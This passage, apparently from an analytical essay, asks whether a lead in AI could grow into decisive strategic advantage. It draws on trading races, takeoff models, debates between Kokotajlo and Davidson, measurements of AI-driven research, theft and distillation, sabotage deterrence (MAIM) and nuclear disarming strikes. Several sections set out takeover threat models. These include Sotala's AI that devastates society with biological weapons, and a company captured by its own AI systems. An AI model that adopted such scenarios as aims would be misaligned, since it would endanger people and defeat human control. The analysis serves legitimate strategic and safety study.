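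Cryptocurrency exchanges provide the best recent test of whether the prize stays constant. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studied a form of arbitrage that takes two trades in quick succession. On Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, the usual time between the trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10. Unlike in the American futures data, the profit from each pair of trades also fell, probably because more firms were competing. So the constant prize found in one mature market need not hold elsewhere. If prizes shrink as firms speed up, a lead in speed is worth even less over time than Budish and colleagues' model implies.

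Some blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency trades, now sell the head start. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) examines this approach. Since April 2025 the Arbitrum network has auctioned a 200-millisecond advantage, with each auction covering one minute. Johnnatan Messias and Christof Ferreira Torres found that two bidders won more than 90 per cent of these auctions. The auctions end some of the spending on cables, but they do not spread the advantage more widely.

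Speed alone also explains less and less of what the biggest trading firms earn. Jane Street, one of the largest, took in about $20.5 billion from trading in 2024, roughly four times the estimated worldwide revenue available from latency arbitrage in shares. Most of its trading revenue must come from other sources, such as better predictions, more capital and a wider range of products.

### From markets to wars

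A trading firm that loses a race can try again a minute later, but a missile crew that loses one may be killed, so a small edge has a different value in combat. Suppose the faster side wins 60 per cent of all exchanges. In a market, it collects 60 per cent of the prizes and its rival gets the other 40. Now suppose each exchange destroys one of the loser's units, and the two sides fight until one has none left.

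| Units on each side at the start | Chance that the faster side wins the battle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 100 | More than 99% |

The same edge that gives a trading firm a somewhat larger share gives an army near-certain victory in a long enough battle. The calculation assumes that the odds stay the same and that neither side can retreat or bring in reinforcements. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the stability of trading as evidence that a speed race between armies would be stable.

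Rules matter as much as survival. As Scharre pointed out, nobody can halt both sides in a war the way an exchange halts trading. A trading firm that cut its rival's cable would also face prosecution, whereas a faster army can attack whatever its rival needs to catch up, such as radars, data centres or factories. Such attacks would lower the erosion rate and could make the army's lead grow, unlike the trading firms' leads, which were profitable but did not grow.

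The result for closely matched rivals probably does apply to armies. If two armies buy the same targeting software to avoid falling behind, both spend money and neither gains much. This should hold best between nuclear powers, because neither can safely try to destroy the other, so both stay in the race, as trading firms do.

Unlike market makers, armies can also hide. A market maker has to display its prices to do any business, so fast firms can always see what to trade against. Iran could keep its launchers underground between attacks, and a faster opponent cannot hit launchers it hasn't found.

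## When AI speeds up AI research

Success in AI research may speed up further research, whereas winning a battle doesn't make an army think faster and winning a trade doesn't shorten a firm's next reaction time. If a company uses its best model to do research that produces a better model, the better model can do the next round of research. The feedback rate in the simple model of a growing lead could then be far higher for AI research than for high-frequency trading, where the winner earned a few pounds and met the same rivals a minute later.

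The loop may not accelerate, because ideas may get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Suppose the first doubling of an AI system's research ability takes 12 months. If every later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and any number of doublings would fit into five years. Researchers call this accelerating case an intelligence explosion. If every later doubling instead takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress slows even though AI does more of the work.

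### The lead and the length of the takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next one. Competing technology projects have usually been between a few months and a few years apart. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably be under way at once, with none far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

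If takeoff lasts three weeks, a leader six months ahead of its nearest rival would be the only one with AI far beyond human ability for more than five months. If takeoff lasts 20 years, a six-month lead is only a fortieth of that time. The leader could also pull further ahead during takeoff, because its AI may already be doing much of the research while its rival still relies on people.

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive relies on the same comparison. In *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of a large lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's army in numbers but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one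 to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could give as large a military advantage.

If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years is equivalent to the 20 or 30 years that Aschenbrenner attributes to the coalition, but a lead of six months is equivalent to only five years. For a lead of months to be decisive, he adds the condition of a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months separate roughly human-level AI from AI well beyond it. He suggests that even before such systems were widely used, they might be able to hack and disable older armed forces.

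The Gulf War doesn't show that deciding faster leads to decisive strategic advantage. Iraq's mistakes contributed to the result, as Biddle argues, and a lead large enough to win a war in 100 hours can still fall far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

### Can a gradual takeoff still produce a winner?

Many people who doubt that takeoff will be sudden conclude that no single project could dominate. They expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth spread over many rivals who copy and trade with one another. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected takeoff to be similar but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that forecast but still put the chance that one project could take over the world at more than 30 per cent.

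Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. He thought Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance against the combined world of 1910. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its rivals, so nobody could use such an advantage. But if progress becomes 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be worth the same 30 years, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be. He considered leads of that length fairly normal in technology.

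The comparison with 1910 is shakier than Kokotajlo allowed. Germany's tanks and aircraft needed more fuel and spare parts than the factories and refineries of 1910 could have supplied. He could answer that Germany would have conquered enough of Europe to rebuild its supplies before it ran out, but that is much harder to judge than the outcome of a battle between two fleets.

Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could stay ahead without finding more ideas than all the others combined. In his model, each project uses all the public ideas plus any it has kept secret, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. Suppose ten projects can all use 1,000 public ideas, and each year a project finds new ones equal to a tenth of those it can use. The leader has 100 secret ideas and each rival has 50. In the first year, the leader finds 110 ideas and the nine rivals find 945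 between them. But if every project keeps its new ideas secret, each rival gains only the 105 it found, so the leader's margin over each rival grows from 50 ideas to 55.

This works only if the leader can keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly during a fast takeoff, since people and institutions would still work at human speed. He also expected investors or a government to support the leader for several years, so it would not have to sell its best ideas to survive. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought one company would leak much less than a whole economy.

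### Ahead in ideas or ahead in time

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had treated a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time. When everyone speeds up, rivals rediscover secret ideas sooner, so a given number of them provides a shorter lead in time.

Suppose the world finds ten useful ideas a year and the leader has 30 that its nearest rival lacks. The rival needs three years to catch up with where the leader is now. If progress becomes ten times faster, the world finds 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 300 such ideas to stay three years ahead.

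A three-year lead at the start is therefore not enough. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, dominance took 30 years at the old pace, or 300 ideas in this example. At the new pace it takes three years, which is also 300 ideas. The leader needs as many secrets as before and still has only 30.

He compared two projects that keep everything secret to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If both accelerate at three metres per second every second, they are 13.5 metres apart when the second car sets off and 76.5 metres apart seven seconds later. His original argument works in that case, because a three-year lead remains three years while its value rises. If only 10 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from its own work and the rest are public, he compares the situation to a strong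 wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks a lot.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that dominance becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread. He still thought it possible, and guessed that a company doing about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to achieve it. He also shifted from imagining a company that defeats a government in war to one that captures its government through lobbying and activism, perhaps after its own AI systems have taken control of the company.

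His correction implies that the share of a company's progress that comes from ideas nobody else can use helps predict whether it could dominate during a takeoff. Its current lead over rivals, measured in months, is a much weaker predictor.

### One strong capability

These arguments mostly treat technology as a single quantity. Kaj Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, asked instead which abilities an AI would need and how good it would have to be at each. He argued that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without being superior in everything. If attack is easier than defence in some field, a fairly small edge there might be enough.

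Sotala gives the example of an AI that can make biological weapons faster than people can develop defences against them, but is only moderately good at logistics and manufacturing. It could devastate society and then expand using factories it had bought legally. His argument does not depend on a sudden takeoff, and under it, how far AI can surpass human intelligence matters much less.

In the simple model, he lowers the decisive threshold instead of increasing the lead. But he adds two considerations that can raise the threshold again. An attacker must be able to rebuild afterwards, which is difficult if it depends on electricity from power stations that people run. The threshold also depends on the attacker's aims, because an AI that cares about the people now alive would have to avoid the most destructive methods and so would need more sophisticated abilities to take over.

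The lead an attacker needs depends on its aims. In the war with Iran, an attacker that didn't care what survived would have needed a much smaller lead than the United States did.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing its economy until all others are negligible by comparison. Tom Davidson explored this route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He described his conclusions as tentative.

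Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output. The growth rate would rise with the size of the economy.

Suppose an economy grows by 5 per cent a year for each unit of its size. An economy of size 2 starts at 10 per cent a year and one of size 1 at 5 per cent, and both rates rise as the economies grow. The size after t years is

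Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − 0.05 × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the starting size.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 2.0 | 101 |

With equal exponential growth, the ratio would still be 2 in every row. The smaller economy in the table reaches size 2 in year 10 and size 10 in year 18, each time exactly ten years after the larger one. Like the second car, it stays a fixed time behind while the gap in size grows enormously.

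In year 10 the formula gives the larger economy an infinite size, so growth has to level off before then. The size at which it levels off matters as much as how fast the economy grows. If both economies stop at size 100, the larger one gets there in year 9.8, when it is 51 times as big as its rival. The smaller one gets there ten years later, and the two are equal again. To make its advantage last, the leader has to do something permanent within those ten years.

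### Trade and the 50 per cent line

Trade makes it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded freely with one another, they would behave like a single larger economy and outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

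A country that leads in AI might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States roughly 70 per cent of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

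No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips pass through factories and suppliers in many countries. Cutting off trade suddenly might reduce everyone's output to a third of its current level. Davidson thinks a leading country could accept that, or withdraw from trade gradually, because an economy that doubles every year, or even every week, would soon make up the loss.

A winning bloc might also split. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to form the bloc in the first place. But Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a bloc with a shared ideology or a single country, whose government can prevent half of it from breaking away.

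He finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. A leader has to invent things that others can copy, and its companies will compete to sell their products abroad. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so even robots designed by American AI might be built mainly in places such as Germany. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way for this to happen is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on exports of AI chips.

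### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo replied that Davidson had overestimated how quickly technology would spread, because rivals would still reverse-engineer products at human speed. If the leader is progressing 100 times as fast as normal, a rival that takes a year to copy a product will finish after the leader has made another century of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo had argued in 2019 that spying would not speed up along with research, and extended the argument to ordinary copying in the reply.

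Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI to help them, either their own country's or a version bought from the leader. Kokotajlo had been imagining that only one side had superintelligence, and he agreed that copying might be nearly 100 times faster if everyone had it. Davidson conceded that an AI six months behind could be too weak to help much during a very fast takeoff.

Their remaining disagreement is about what happens when AI stops improving so quickly. Davidson expects rivals to get nearly equal AI at that point, which gives them time to catch up if building robots and factories still takes many years. Kokotajlo expects the industrial expansion to overlap with the rapid improvement in AI, so that the leader has more than half of the world's useful machinery before anyone catches up. The disagreement depends on how fast robots would build more robots, which neither can measure.

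In Davidson's calculation, whether a single company could overtake the rest of the world depends heavily on how fast its machinery can double. Suppose a company gets a monopoly on advanced AI, acquires $1 trillion of machinery, and has nine months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's machinery doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion and overtakes the rest of the world. But Davidson estimated that just after human-level AI, machinery would take about a year to double, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances, because the relevant period is after the explosion in AI, when its systems would be far more capable. He still considers this outcome unlikely.

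A leader could also make a temporary lead permanent by seizing resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, of which only about a billionth reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the energy that misses the Earth, it would keep its share even after others caught up in technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country with only 60 per cent of output could take much more than 60 per cent of these resources, since that depends on whether the first to arrive in space can shut others out.

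### How much research AI does now

The feedback rate is no longer purely hypothetical. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. AI took part in more than 90 per cent of the work, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The 26 per cent figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

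Its competitor OpenAI has similar tools. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

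These figures measure effort, which can rise much faster than progress. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

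A company can make faster progress without widening its lead. Kokotajlo's correction implies that if two rivals both double their pace, a six-month gap between them shrinks to three months unless the leader gains more secrets. The public ratings that Raman and colleagues studied have been converging, but a leader could still be pulling ahead with models it has not released.

Anthropic is keeping some ideas to itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo's argument depends on this kind of secrecy, but because of the redactions, outsiders cannot tell how much the secrets are worth.

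### Better experiments from the same chips

AI research involves choosing experiments as well as writing the code for them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the first skill separately by giving AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model under test described each experiment, and a second AI system, the same one every time, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt had 40 hours on one advanced chip. Under the same conditions, 24 human experts worked on the problems, at least two on each, and the researchers compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

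The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that human standard, meaning it would need about 17 hours of chip time to reach a result that takes the expert 40. The uncertainty is large because there were only eight problems, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times. On average, the model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Chip-time efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

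The same test shows no acceleration when models are scored only on the quality of their final results, regardless of the chip time they used. By this measure, their scores relative to the experts doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of their best results is improving no faster than before. The efficiency would greatly benefit a company that needs many routine improvements, but would be less useful to one stuck on a problem nobody can solve.

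Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency figures into an existing forecasting model. The forecast probability that better judgement about experiments could sustain an intelligence explosion by itself rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn assumed that the recent trend would continue and that the test represents real research. The test problems gave quick, easily checked results, but many research questions do not.

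### Is computing power the slow step?

A researcher with ten good ideas but only enough chips to test one can't progress ten times as fast. After Claude began writing most of Anthropic's code, checking that code had become the constraint by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Better AI may eventually do the checking, but it can't replace the chips that experiments run on.

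OpenAI describes computing power as another limit on progress that may become more important as others disappear. Last August, when the company restricted work on its strongest models for security reasons, the chips allocated to them fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. This is what one would expect if they had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on.

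Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a formula for how labour and chips combine:

pace of software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research computing power<sup>0.45</sup>

Labour here includes both people and AI. The formula gives the following results.

| Increase in research labour | Pace with the same chips | Pace with twice the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times faster | 2 times faster |
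| 4 times | 2.1 times faster | 2.9 times faster |
| 10 times | 3.5 times faster | 4.8 times faster |
| 100 times | 12.6 times faster | 17.2 times faster |

Extra labour brings diminishing gains but never reaches a ceiling, unlike in the air strike example, where flight time set a limit. This is a strong assumption. If some experiments take three months even on all of a company's chips, no number of AI researchers could speed them up.

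Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used this formula to challenge METR's figure of 80 per cent. A company whose researchers become more productive has more ideas to test, and so a strong reason to buy more chips for experiments. Once Tadepalli included the growth in chips for experiments, AI's share of the acceleration fell below half. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR had ruled out a different explanation, faster growth in the computing power used to train models. AI arguably deserves credit for the extra chips too, if it was the reason for buying them, but money and chip production limit how fast that feedback loop can run.

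Estimates of the gain in labour differ as well. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this makes researchers at least twice as productive if the code is as good as before, though some colleagues disagree. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress with AI would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* instead argues that making researchers 40 times faster would much more than double progress. Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would be about 7.6 times as fast.

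If chips matter this much, a rival can offset better AI by owning more of them. Suppose the leader's AI makes its research labour twice as productive as its rival's, but the rival has three times as many chips for experiments. By the same formula, the leader's advantage in labour multiplies its rate of progress by 1.46, while the rival's advantage in chips multiplies its rate by 1.64, so the rival progresses about 12 per cent faster. The leader's lead would shrink until its labour became about 2.5 times as productive as its rival's.

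## What could stop an AI lead from becoming dominance

Rivals can close the gap without matching a leader's research, by stealing its models or training their own on its answers. Governments can sabotage the leader's data centres, and a state with nuclear weapons can threaten to retaliate even if its own AI is years out of date.

How well these responses work depends partly on how large a lead dominance requires. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is a level of AI that lets its owner dominate everyone who has not reached it. In *Against racing to AGI*, they imagine AI improving through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals could then avoid being dominated by staying close behind the leader.

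### Theft, imitation and leaks

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-funded state. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to raise them to level four or five. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race, but he is just as worried about theft. In *Situational Awareness*, he warns that China could steal a copy of an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps a faster one if it took fewer precautions.

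A rival that steals the leader's best model still needs chips to keep up. Suppose it has only a tenth as many as the leader. The leader can run ten times as many AI researchers and experiments, so by Greenblatt's formula its software improves ten times as fast. After one month, the rival would need another nine months to reach the point the leader has already reached. One theft closes the gap only briefly, so the rival would have to keep stealing newer models.

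Rivals can also copy a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, and concluded that the practice could undercut American limits on chip sales to China.

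Ideas also spread through people and papers. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and thinks that in a few years America's lead in algorithms could be worth as much as ten or even a hundred times more computing power. But an employee can take an algorithm to a new job without copying any files. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that people still moved between the leading companies and countries. Many of the best models also had open weights, so anyone could download them.

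### The measured gaps

The leading companies have been very close in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single capability score. Google took the record from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, with a score of 144.6 against 142.7, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Google's lead was worth about seven weeks of progress. The ratings that Raman and colleagues studied suggest that gaps across the field have narrowed since then.

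The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI finds that every record-setting model on the same index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

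On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Only those two models placed above it in a broader ranking. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, and that a headline put the gap at a "couple of weeks".

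A week after the release, British and American government testers published a very different result for hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, with 41 known flaws in browser software, the best American models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

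The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, but the public versions refuse some requests for help with hacking, so a rival that trains on their answers would see few good examples. A Chinese model can therefore be almost level with American ones at building websites but far behind at breaking into computers, and only the second skill could help disable an enemy's forces.

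Gaps given as percentages are harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 per cent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. On a test with a maximum score of 100, models scoring 97 and 94 are about 3 per cent apart, but the weaker one makes twice as many mistakes.

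A gap measured in months can also mislead when progress speeds up. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV reports. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best open and closed models since January 2026, or eight points on its index. At 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the best models have improved faster in 2026. If so, some of the apparent catching up comes from Kokotajlo's effect, in which the same lead in ability becomes a shorter lead in time.

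The newest reports suggest that the gap may widen again. The United States has restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their blocks on distillation. These measures are delaying important Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) says in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. These delays suggest that a leader can deliberately lower its rivals' copying rate, but the two measures came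 at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Will the leaks dry up?

The strongest reply is that these leaks belong to a period when people do the research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", whose believers expect that once AI systems do most of the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. The researchers will then be mostly AI systems, which don't resign, and an employee who does resign will know much less about how the newest system works. A company can also stop publishing, as Anthropic did with the evidence it asked METR to redact, and keep its strongest model for its own research so that rivals can't train on its answers.

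Gan's model of a leader and a follower gives a rough idea of how copying limits a lead. With copying at 10.6 per cent a month, the gap settled at about 38 points. If copying fell by half and nothing else changed, the gap would settle at about 75 points, but half of that increase would take 13 months. If copying stopped, the gap would grow by four points every month without limit. Halving copying therefore helps a leader only slowly, unless its own research also speeds up.

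Automation may also make leaks much larger. A company whose knowledge is spread over a thousand employees loses a little of it whenever one leaves. If that knowledge is in the weights of an automated researcher, a single theft could give a rival the equivalent of the entire research staff. AI could help companies find and repair the security flaws that thieves exploit, but it could also help the thieves, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody knows yet which side will gain more.

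Secrecy also costs money, because a company that keeps its best model to itself can't sell it and needs another way to pay for chips. Kokotajlo expected investors or a government to cover the cost for several years. That is plausible for a project with state backing, but a company that depends on subscriptions would have to let its customers, and therefore its rivals, use something close to its best model.

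Leaks through staff and papers will probably shrink as AI does more of the research. How much rivals can learn through distillation depends on what the leader sells. Theft is the largest uncertainty, and a leader would have to prevent it almost completely to bring the erosion rate near zero.

### Sabotage before the leader finishes

A state that expects a rival to dominate it has good reason to interfere while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this idea, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build superintelligence for itself, its rivals would secretly sabotage the project, then attack its computers openly, and bomb its data centres as a last resort. No state would try, because each would expect this response.

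Sabotage works even against a leader whose research is very fast, because it can destroy things that are slow to replace. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead, and an attack on a data centre delays it by six months. Its lead falls to three months without its rival speeding up.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman explain in *The Manhattan Trap* why a government might risk such an attack on a nuclear power. It might expect a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike to lead only to a limited war, and prefer that to permanent insecurity. They think a state could race without risking an attack only if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do or thought they could win the race themselves. The last case requires a close race that the leader might lose, so a large, obvious lead is the most likely to provoke an attack.

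Whether a rival attacks depends on how likely it thinks the leader's AI project is to succeed. Suppose a government counts being dominated as a loss of 100 and the likely harm to itself from attempting sabotage, including the risk of war, as a loss of 10. Suppose also that sabotage would halve the project's chance of success. If the government puts that chance at 30 per cent, sabotage reduces its expected loss from domination by 15, so sabotage is worthwhile. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent, the reduction is only 5, so it does nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works only if every important government already believes in it, since a leader that expects no attack will carry on until one comes.

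*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that MAIM also needs AI projects to have security strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch the work and disrupt it. Today's largest training runs need many thousands of chips, which makes them easy to see and attack, but this could change. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. They rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high.

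Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have seldom severely damaged a chosen target, even in wars between states with strong hacking forces. If AI systems learn to repair their own company's software and guards keep saboteurs out, rivals might be left with only missiles, the most dangerous option. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a powerful model there.

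Progress can also continue without the largest data centres. Better chips and algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI, and developers are learning to spread training over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to delay AI progress but not to stop it permanently. Even a delay can help rivals a great deal by giving them more time to copy the leader. But if an intelligence explosion took only a few months, governments would have to notice it, agree on what it meant and attack within that time.

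### What a disarming strike would need

Nuclear weapons let a state refuse demands from a much stronger one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gives the example of Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's. The United States can put pressure on Russia, but it can't safely force Russia to give up its territory or government, because Russia can threaten nuclear escalation over anything it cares about enough.

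This protection depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, in November 2025, and Lalwani described three ways to remove this capability. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the networks its leaders use to order a launch, or build defences that stop the missiles it fires back.

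Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can patrol for months across tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely works underwater because seawater blocks nearly all electromagnetic waves. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and modern submarines make less noise than the sea around them. Nuclear submarines have collided because they couldn't detect each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, and underwater drones could follow anything that might be a submarine. But Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine may gain nothing.

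Mobile launchers on land are a better target for AI. They are lorries that carry missiles between hiding places, often at night or under cloud. Satellites already collect more pictures than analysts can study, and countries such as China parade their launchers through the capital, which gives rivals images to train their software on. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. The defender has cheap countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers or driving faster.

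Command networks might be the easiest part to attack. Even well-targeted bombs cannot destroy a bunker 700 metres underground, but the computers that connect it to the missiles may be vulnerable to malware. However, an attacker cannot test its malware on the real network first, and the defender can delegate authority in advance in case it loses its leaders. Every British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, to be opened if an attack destroys the government. Pre-delegated authority also kept Iran's provincial commands fighting after the opening strikes in 2026.

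### Why 95 per cent may not be enough

Suppose a country has 400 nuclear warheads and an attacker destroys 95 per cent of them. The remaining 20 could still destroy 20 cities. Destroying 95 per cent of an enemy's tanks would win almost any battle, but the same result against nuclear weapons could be a disaster for the attacker.

The chance of destroying every submarine and launcher also falls quickly as their number rises, as with Iran's 31 commands. The table assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

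| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The attempts might not be independent. If the same software guides every strike, the strikes could all succeed or many could fail together. The attacker might then have a 95 per cent chance of complete success, far higher than in the table. Its leaders would still be accepting a one in 20 chance of nuclear retaliation. If retaliation would kill 50 million of their people, the expected death toll is 2.5 million.

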